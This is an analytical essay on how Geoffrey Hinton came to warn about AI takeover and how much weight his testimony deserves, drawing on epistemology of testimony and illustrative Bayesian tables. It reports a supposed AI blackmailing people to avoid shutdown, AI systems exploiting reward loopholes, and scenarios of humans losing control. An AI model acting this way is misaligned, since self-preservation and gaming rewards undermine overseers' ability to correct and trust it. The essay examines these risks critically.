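A search found no statement by Hinton about having read *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky's essays, though he has given many interviews and may have mentioned them in one. He knew of Yudkowsky by June 2025, when he called Yudkowsky's position extreme in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post. In the same interview, he said he had been slow to understand that machines might one day become smarter than people, and that others had recognised the risk 20 years earlier. He did not name them, but that would be about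 2005, when Yudkowsky was writing the chapter in which he warned of it.

Hinton said he was slow to worry that neural networks would overtake people because the networks of 20 or 30 years ago were so much worse than us at seeing, understanding speech and using language that the worry seemed silly. The journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed him in 1983, remembers him as an energetic advocate of an unfashionable idea. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (2026), Wright suggests that even Hinton did not then fully see what the idea could lead to.

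Professional opinion may also have kept researchers from taking Bostrom seriously. David Duvenaud, another Toronto computer scientist, began to specialise in AI safety in about 2021 and told Toronto Life that he had feared the move would make his students harder to employ. But this pressure probably mattered less to Hinton than to most people. He had spent decades defending neural networks against colleagues who thought they were nonsense, and he told Thompson that he is always very happy to hold a belief that most people don't share.

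Yann LeCun gave a less flattering account after Hinton spoke at Cambridge in May 2023. He wrote on Twitter that Hinton had "only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago" and had not previously thought that machines were close to human-level AI. LeCun was right about the dates and, as far as the interviews show, about when Hinton began to think about the subject at length. He was wrong if he meant that the problem of control was new to Hinton. The timing doesn't show that Hinton's reasoning was bad, but it does mean that he had spent far less time looking for faults in it than Bostrom and Yudkowsky had.

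### The people around him

Even if Hinton never read Bostrom's book, its arguments could have reached him through people who had. Much of AI safety research grew out of the work of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their readers, and by 2023 several people close to Hinton had joined the field. In a talk at the University of Toronto that October, he told students to work on AI safety and pointed out that top researchers were already doing so. According to the university, he named Grosse, Duvenaud and his own former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

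Hinton did not simply adopt his colleagues' views. His central argument is about machines that seek control, which makes it closer to Bostrom's than to that of Duvenaud, a colleague at his own university. Duvenaud told Toronto Life that his main worry does not require a machine that wants power. He expects companies and countries to hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse will fall behind. Eventually, people will have been squeezed out of the important positions in their own civilisation, though no machine ever tried to remove them. Hinton told Lambert something similar, that people will be unable to switch the machines off because they will depend on them completely.

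Sutskever may have had some influence on Hinton's later proposal to give machines maternal instincts. In July 2023 OpenAI chose Sutskever and a colleague to lead a team that would work on controlling superintelligence. Sutskever told Toronto Life that the aim was to imprint on such a system, with great strength and permanence, a wish to serve people. Hinton also wants to build in a lasting motive, but he wants the machine to care for people as a mother does and has rejected the idea of an obedient assistant. He had already mentioned the hardwired bond between mother and baby in 2015, so he could have developed the proposal without Sutskever's help.

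### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio changed his mind at about the same time as Hinton, but he gave a simpler reason. In a 2017 TED talk he had told people to set aside their fears, because machines were still very far from understanding the world as well as a two-year-old. When Lambert reminded him of this in June 2023 and said it sounded like LeCun, Bengio agreed that he used to say the same thing. "But then came ChatGPT", he said. He had thought it would be decades before machines passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

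Hinton was especially struck that the improvement had come without much scientific progress. Companies had mostly trained the same kind of model on more data with more powerful computers. He reasoned that if this could produce such a jump, better algorithms might produce another at any time, and he thought he had a fairly good idea of what was missing.

This resembles Hinton's third step, the surprise at what the new models could do. In that interview Bengio did not rely on comparing backpropagation with the brain, or on copies that pool their learning. He also gave Lambert a reason, not among Hinton's six steps, for thinking that control would be difficult. He said that it is very hard to write a reward that makes an AI system do exactly what its designers want, and that the system usually finds loopholes.

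Bengio and Hinton were in touch, and Hinton told Thompson a year later that they had very similar views about the dangers. But they did not act together at first. Bengio signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Hinton told Rothman that he refused to sign because China would not pause.

### From refusing a pause to asking for a ban

Hinton and Bengio were listed first among the signatories of a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Five years earlier, Hinton had told Ford that people should worry about nuclear war and an engineered virus instead of AI.

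That statement asked for no particular policy, but in October 2023 Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts proposed several measures, none of which would have stopped companies from building more powerful models. They asked the leading AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on making their systems safe and ethical, and asked governments to keep a register of large AI systems, require reports of dangerous behaviour, and protect whistleblowers.

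In October 2025 Hinton went much further. He and Bengio signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, as it had the pause letter that Hinton would not sign. Its president, Max Tegmark, had hosted a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015 at which Bostrom, whose book had warned about superintelligence, tried to persuade AI researchers to take the subject seriously.

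The two decisions can be reconciled. Hinton had objected that a pause would not work while China carried on, and he told Rothman in 2023 that something like a United Nations that really worked might be able to stop AI. A prohibition that governments agreed on and enforced would at least be the kind of measure that could meet his objection. It would also apply only to superintelligence, so companies could still build the medical and scientific tools he has always wanted.

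His argument also moved closer to the older ones. In March 2023 CBS News asked him whether computers might soon come up with their own ideas for improving themselves. He said they might, and that people would have to think hard about how to control that, but he did not use the idea in the argument he gave in May. By 2026 he was warning in interviews about recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, on which Yudkowsky had based his case 20 years earlier.

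Hinton's vocabulary changed too. In 2018 he dismissed "ultra-intelligent systems", a term close to the one Good used in 1965. In 2026 he used Bostrom's word, "superintelligence", as an established technical term, for instance in his November PBS interview.

This later agreement is weak evidence of how he reached his view in 2023. By the time of that agreement, he had spent three years signing statements with safety researchers and discussing their experiments, so he would probably have picked up their terms and some of their reasoning whatever he had started with. In an interview with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he asked how many examples Kantrowitz knew of a much smarter thing being controlled by a much less smart one. He had made the same point to Khatchadourian in 2015, but he now added the argument about self-preservation, and said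 that a machine would do things like blackmail people to stay in existence.

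## How much independent evidence does his change of mind give?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been warning for years that people might lose control of AI when Hinton began to say the same in May 2023. Anyone who had heard their warnings now had another, very distinguished believer to take into account. How much evidence his agreement adds depends on how good a judge he is and on whether he would have agreed with the earlier writers even if they were wrong.

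### When another believer adds nothing

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether counting the experts on each side helps. He gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers give a stranger no more reason to accept the guru's opinion than the guru alone does, even though each follower is right as often as the guru. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people who all repeat it uncritically gives no more reason to believe it than hearing it from one.

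A follower's agreement can add no evidence even if he doesn't copy the guru blindly. He might agree only 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, but his agreement still adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman described two ways a second opinion can add evidence. The second person may reach the belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does. Or he may listen to the first person's reasons, think of objections the first person missed, and agree only after finding that the objections fail.

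Philosophers who disagree about how to weigh other people's opinions still accept that independence matters. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, considers two people with equally good track records who study the same evidence and reach different conclusions, for instance about whether an accused man is guilty. Adam Elga argued in 2007 that such people should give each other's opinions equal weight. Kelly objected that this ignores whether one of them has judged the evidence correctly, and that a rational person considers the evidence itself as well as the opinions about it. But in 2010 Elga called it "completely uncontroversial" that a further opinion should count only as far as it is independent of those already counted, and Kelly wrote that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Barnett quotes both remarks in *Belief Dependence* (2019).

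### Putting numbers on a second report

Goldman's reasoning leads to a simple formula. Let H be the claim in question, R1 the first person's report that H is true, and R2 the second person's. For someone who has already heard R1, hearing R2 multiplies the odds on H by:

P(R2 | H, R1) / P(R2 | not-H, R1)

The top line is the chance that the second person would report H if H were true and the first person had already reported it. The bottom line is the same chance if H were false. The two reports are conditionally independent if, given whether H is true, the first doesn't change the chance of the second.

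Suppose a listener initially gives H a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. The first report is four times as likely if H is true as if H is false, so the odds become 4 to 9. The table shows what different second reports would then add.

| What the listener hears | Ratio | Odds on H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A first report | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
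| Then a second, independent report | 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Or a second that largely follows the first | 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2 | 4.8 to 9 | 35% |
| Or a second that was equally likely either way | 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such ratios for Hinton or anyone else in this debate. They show that the value of a second person's agreement as evidence depends heavily on his willingness to disagree. The person in the fourth row agrees with the first person 90 per cent of the time when H is true, but also 75 per cent of the time when it is false, so his agreement is weak evidence for H.

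Agreement from someone who copies an answer can provide more evidence if they also check it. Barnett imagines two students who each answer logic problems correctly five times out of six. One student's answer deserves 83 per cent confidence, and if the other reaches it independently, the figure rises to 96 per cent. Barnett also considers a student who copies the answer but has an even chance of catching any mistake. If this student never rejects a right answer, he is twice as likely to agree when the answer is right as when it is wrong, and his agreement raises confidence to 91 per cent.

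### Dependence without copying

Some philosophers think Goldman was too strict. David Coady argued in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not generally true. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that dependent opinions usually count. A sensible person who relies on someone else first considers whether the source is reliable and watches for signs of error, so his trust gives others a reason to trust the source too. Lackey argued that someone who merely parrots another person is irrational, so we can dismiss his opinion without a special rule about dependence.

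Barnett defines dependence by predictability. A second opinion depends completely on the first if anyone who knew the first could have been certain of the second in advance. For example, when a student copies his neighbour's answer, his copying adds evidence if he might have judged her unreliable and refused, but it adds none if everyone already knew that he trusted her.

On this definition, people can depend on one another even if they have never met. In Barnett's example, Dawn tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the way the chicken struts. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the odds are still even, because everyone who used the strut was bound to give the same answer.

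Hinton and Bengio had been in touch, but even if they had never spoken, their views would not have been fully independent, because both were reacting to the same few language models. If fluent chatbots are a misleading sign of how close machines are to human intelligence, they could have misled both men. Their agreement that machines may soon overtake people is therefore stronger evidence than one man's opinion, but weaker than two independent opinions would be.

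Barnett also found that when two people have different strengths, and so rarely make the same mistake, their agreement is stronger evidence than independent agreement. Hinton, a neural network researcher, and Bostrom, a philosopher, might be such a pair, but this would help only if each had worked through the same step of the argument separately. Bostrom did not rely on Hinton's comparison of backpropagation with the brain, and Hinton may have taken the point about subgoals from people who knew Bostrom's work.

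### One witness on two claims

Hinton's testimony therefore deserves different weight on each of his two claims. He based the capability claim largely on his own research, which had little to do with the earlier warnings, so a listener can treat it as close to independent. The independence of the control claim is more doubtful. Barnett describes a case that fits it well, where one person thinks of an argument and another finds it convincing. He says to ask how likely the second person was to be persuaded if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad.

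The signs are mixed for Hinton. He heard Bostrom speak in 2015 and carried on with his research, so he did not accept such arguments easily. But by the spring of 2023 he was already frightened and was talking to people who shared his fear, so he might well have accepted a flawed argument that supported it. The table's ratio of 1.2 is reasonable for someone in this position.

Suppose a listener gives the capability claim a probability of 0.3 and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 0.2 chance that people will lose control. The overall risk is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. After hearing Hinton's testimony, she doubles the first number to 0.6, which requires a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The risk doubles to 0.12, although she has learned nothing about what goals machines would have. The last two rows below show what happens if his testimony also changes the second number.

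| How she treats his testimony | Capability claim | Loss of control, if capability claim is true | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not heard it | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| As evidence on capability only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Also as weak evidence on control (ratio 1.2) | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| As equally good evidence on both (ratio 3.5) | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Hinton has spent 50 years on how networks learn, but when he spoke out he had thought at length about control for only a few months. A listener who assumes that an expert on neural networks is equally expert on control estimates the risk at 0.28 instead of 0.12.

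Hinton's testimony about capability is also less useful now that the models of 2026 exist. Someone who has seen what they can do might already give the capability claim a probability of 0.95. The same likelihood ratio of 3.5 would raise that only to 0.985, and the overall risk from 0.19 to about 0.20. Most of her remaining uncertainty would be about control, where his testimony is weakest.

### What a reversal is worth

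People tend to defend a view on which they have built a career, so a reversal can be good evidence. Perhaps Hinton had only a 20 per cent chance of giving up his belief in the brain's superiority if he ought to, and a 5 per cent chance if he ought not to. He would then be unlikely to change his mind in either case, but four times as likely to do so if the change was warranted. By his own account, though, the reversal also means he had been wrong about his main subject for about 50 years.

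Hinton also had something to lose by changing his mind, because his new view cast doubt on the value of his life's work. In November 2026 he said that people might have been better off if they had never developed AI, according to the Greek news site iefimerida, which relayed an interview he gave the *Guardian*. He also told the makers of a documentary that he felt a duty to speak and had to stake his whole reputation on it. He had less to lose than a mid-career researcher would have, since he was 75, about to retire, and no longer needed research funding.

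Selective attention weakens the evidence more. Newspapers report it when a famous researcher changes sides, but rarely when one keeps the same view. Suppose 20 researchers were eminent enough to make the news, and each had the same chance of converting as Hinton, 20 per cent if the claim is true and 5 per cent if it is false. The chance that at least one converts is then 99 per cent if the claim is true and 64 per cent if it is false. The ratio is about 1.5, so someone who learns only that an eminent researcher has changed his mind should move from 10 per cent to 15 per cent, rather than to 31 per cent.

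### LeCun's dissent

To correct for this, we can choose the experts first and then find out what they think. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are an obvious group, and they split two to one, with LeCun disagreeing with Hinton. LeCun worked under Hinton as a young researcher and shares his expertise on neural networks, so that expertise alone does not lead to Hinton's conclusion. When the *New Statesman* asked Hinton in 2023 for the strongest argument against his own position, he began with LeCun, who "thinks its rubbish". He said it all came down to whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying (Marginal Revolution reproduces the passage). A year later he told Thompson that he thought AI was already intelligent, whereas LeCun thought a cat was more intelligent (Digital Watch has the transcript).

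If a listener gives LeCun's denial as much weight as Hinton's warning, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. It cancels out the warning and lowers her estimate from 31 per cent back to 10.

LeCun's disagreement with Hinton is weaker evidence because it was predictable. He had been arguing since at least 2019 that machines would have no drive to dominate, and he worked for Meta, which was building large language models. GPT-4 could also answer the kind of question about pushed tables that he had said models could never learn to answer from text, which counts against his view of language models more than against Hinton's. But LeCun saw the same new models as Hinton in 2023 and was not persuaded, which is some evidence that they did not settle the matter. On control, the two differ mainly over whether designers can give machines safe objectives, and neither has a track record on that question.

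Different ways of averaging LeCun's and Hinton's estimates give very different results. LeCun has put the risk of catastrophe below 0.01 per cent, less than the chance that an asteroid will wipe people out. Hinton's usual figure is 10 to 20 per cent. The ordinary average of 0.01 and 15, the midpoint of Hinton's range, is about 7.5 per cent. Another kind of average, found by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, gives about 0.4 per cent. The rule that equally good judges deserve equal weight doesn't determine which average to use, and philosophers still disagree about the rule itself. Martin Justin notes that someone had already declared it dead, but he defends a version of it in *More hope for conciliationism* (2025).

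Hinton's figure is also not extreme among AI researchers. In a 2023 survey, they gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent for the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. Their answers aren't independent either, since most of them read the same papers and news.

### How to read "10 to 20 per cent"

Hinton usually puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, which takes into account that others think it is lower. In June 2024 he told METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that his own impression was more than 50 per cent. Adjusting for other people's opinions is a sensible way to form an overall judgement, but averaging the adjusted figure with LeCun's may count the sceptics twice. When combining the views of several experts, the higher figure is better evidence of what Hinton himself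 thinks.

In a 2025 interview that Fortune quoted, he said the chance that machines would take control was very likely more than 1 per cent and very likely less than 99, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. That range rules out almost nothing. He then gave 10 to 20 per cent as a "wild guess" and said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk. He offered no calculation for either range and no reason for the narrower one.

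It is also unclear which event the figure refers to. Fortune described it as the chance that machines take over, and Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, as the chance of societal collapse. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* describes it as the chance of catastrophic harm, and Infobae as the chance of human extinction in the coming decades. These are different events, since a society could collapse and recover, and people could lose control to machines that kept them alive.

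Hinton told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that he gives numbers to show that the risk is serious. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him as saying that people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He added that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

The exact number hardly matters for this purpose. If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as the sacrifice needed to prevent it, prevention is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1 per cent. But a passenger loses little by waiting for the next bus, whereas stopping AI would mean giving up benefits that Hinton expects to be large, such as better medical care. His example therefore supports strong precautions more clearly than it supports stopping AI.

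### Jensen Huang's attack

The best-known attack on the figure came in September 2026 from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. On Ezra Klein's podcast, he said the figure was not grounded in science or research. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", he said, as Scribner reported. He thought such predictions did harm, for example by discouraging young people from going to college. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, adds that Huang called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and brought up Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists.

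Huang was right that Hinton's figure isn't a scientific estimate, as Hinton himself had told CNN a month earlier. The objection applies equally to Huang's claim that there was no chance at all of AI destroying the world by 2030. Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Their numbers don't clearly conflict, because Huang's covers only the years to 2030 and Hinton's covers decades. If the warnings discourage students, that is a reason to word them carefully, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

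Hinton also pointed out to NDTV Profit that Huang wants to sell more chips. That motive affects how much weight Huang's opinion deserves, though it doesn't rebut his argument. Goldman lists distorting interests among the things a novice should check for when judging an expert. The head of a chip company would probably deny the danger whether or not it was real, so Huang's denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

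### Hinton's forecasting record

Ajker Patrika reports a more sweeping charge from the same podcast, that all of Hinton's predictions have turned out wrong, but his record is mixed. Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about experts, because people who could not have made a forecast can often tell later whether it came true.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| From early in his career: networks that start with random weights can learn complicated things | Right, though most of the field disagreed |
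| 2015: no AI before 2070 | Looks much too late |
| 2016: by 2021, machines will be much better than clinicians at reading medical images | Wrong |
| October 2023: within five years, AI may well reason better than people | Right in mathematics after about three |
| Late 2026: an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl by 2027 | Not yet due |

Hinton's first forecast was the most important. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), he recalled that most computer scientists thought neural networks were nonsense, because they believed that learning anything complicated required a lot of built-in structure. He disagreed for decades and was right. Being right about this shows good judgement about what networks can learn, which is the subject of his capability claim.

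The radiology forecast was wrong in two ways. Hinton told Thompson in 2024 that he had overestimated the rate of progress, and that machines would need another five to ten years. He said they were already comparable with quite good experts on many kinds of image. He had also mistaken one part of a radiologist's work for the whole. Ten years after the forecast, hospitals use AI in nearly every area of radiology, but there is still a shortage of radiologists, as The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* notes. His larger argument could contain a similar mistake if machines that reason better than people would need much more than reasoning to take control.

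Hinton's predicted date for machines overtaking radiologists was too early, and his predicted date for AI in general was too late. This record suggests that his dates are unreliable, but not that he is an alarmist. None of these forecasts was about whether machines would resist human control, so they provide little evidence of how well he can predict that. A forecast of human extinction is especially hard to score, because nobody would survive to confirm it.

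### Does his word still matter once the argument is public?

Hinton has explained his reasons many times, and anyone can now examine them. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky explains why an expert's opinion counts for less once the arguments behind it are known. In his example, a garden sprinkler is on 10 per cent of the time at night, and when it is on there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Once she knows that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, whether or not it is night. An expert's opinion plays the same role as the time of day. It suggests that good arguments exist, but it adds much less for someone who has heard the arguments and can judge them.

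Yudkowsky accepts that authority always carries some weight, because a real expert is more likely to know about evidence on the other side. How much weight it carries depends on how hard the argument is to judge. Anyone who can do simple arithmetic can check that copies of a network gain by averaging their gradients, so Hinton's endorsement adds almost nothing to that step. The point about subgoals is also short enough to judge without him. His testimony counts most for his belief that backpropagation beats the brain's method, because that belief rests partly on his years of work on brain-like methods, which an outsider can't repeat.

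Members of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, discussed the same problem when Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024. The thread was titled *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, where "x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The person who started the thread had hardly changed their view because of either Hinton or LeCun, and guessed that people mentioned Hinton only because he impressed the public and those in power. Several people agreed. One said that somebody with a sophisticated model of the problem shouldn't change their view much because of Hinton's opinion, but that his opinion was a clear signal to outsiders that the concern was credible.

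Another reply took Hinton's worry as evidence that worrying about AI "isn't silly", not as evidence that the worry is correct. Many people dismiss the subject without looking at the arguments, which is harder to do when someone with deep technical knowledge and no obvious reason to exaggerate takes it seriously. Even a small change in belief can matter here. Under the formula, someone who gives the risk 1 per cent and hears a report with a ratio of 4 moves only to about 4 per cent, but that may be enough to make her read the arguments.

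In a June 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the AI-risk movement relied on one-sentence statements backed by signatures, and suggested looking more closely at what the signatories believe. A long list of names is weak evidence if many people signed because the first few had.

One LessWrong commenter suggested that Hinton might have seen more advanced models inside Google. If so, his word would deserve extra weight, since outsiders could not check what he had seen. But the models he cites from that time are PaLM, whose explanations of jokes Google had published in 2022, and GPT-4, which the public could use. His later forecasts do draw on private information from people inside the big companies, but a listener who has already heard it from them should not count it as new evidence when Hinton repeats it.
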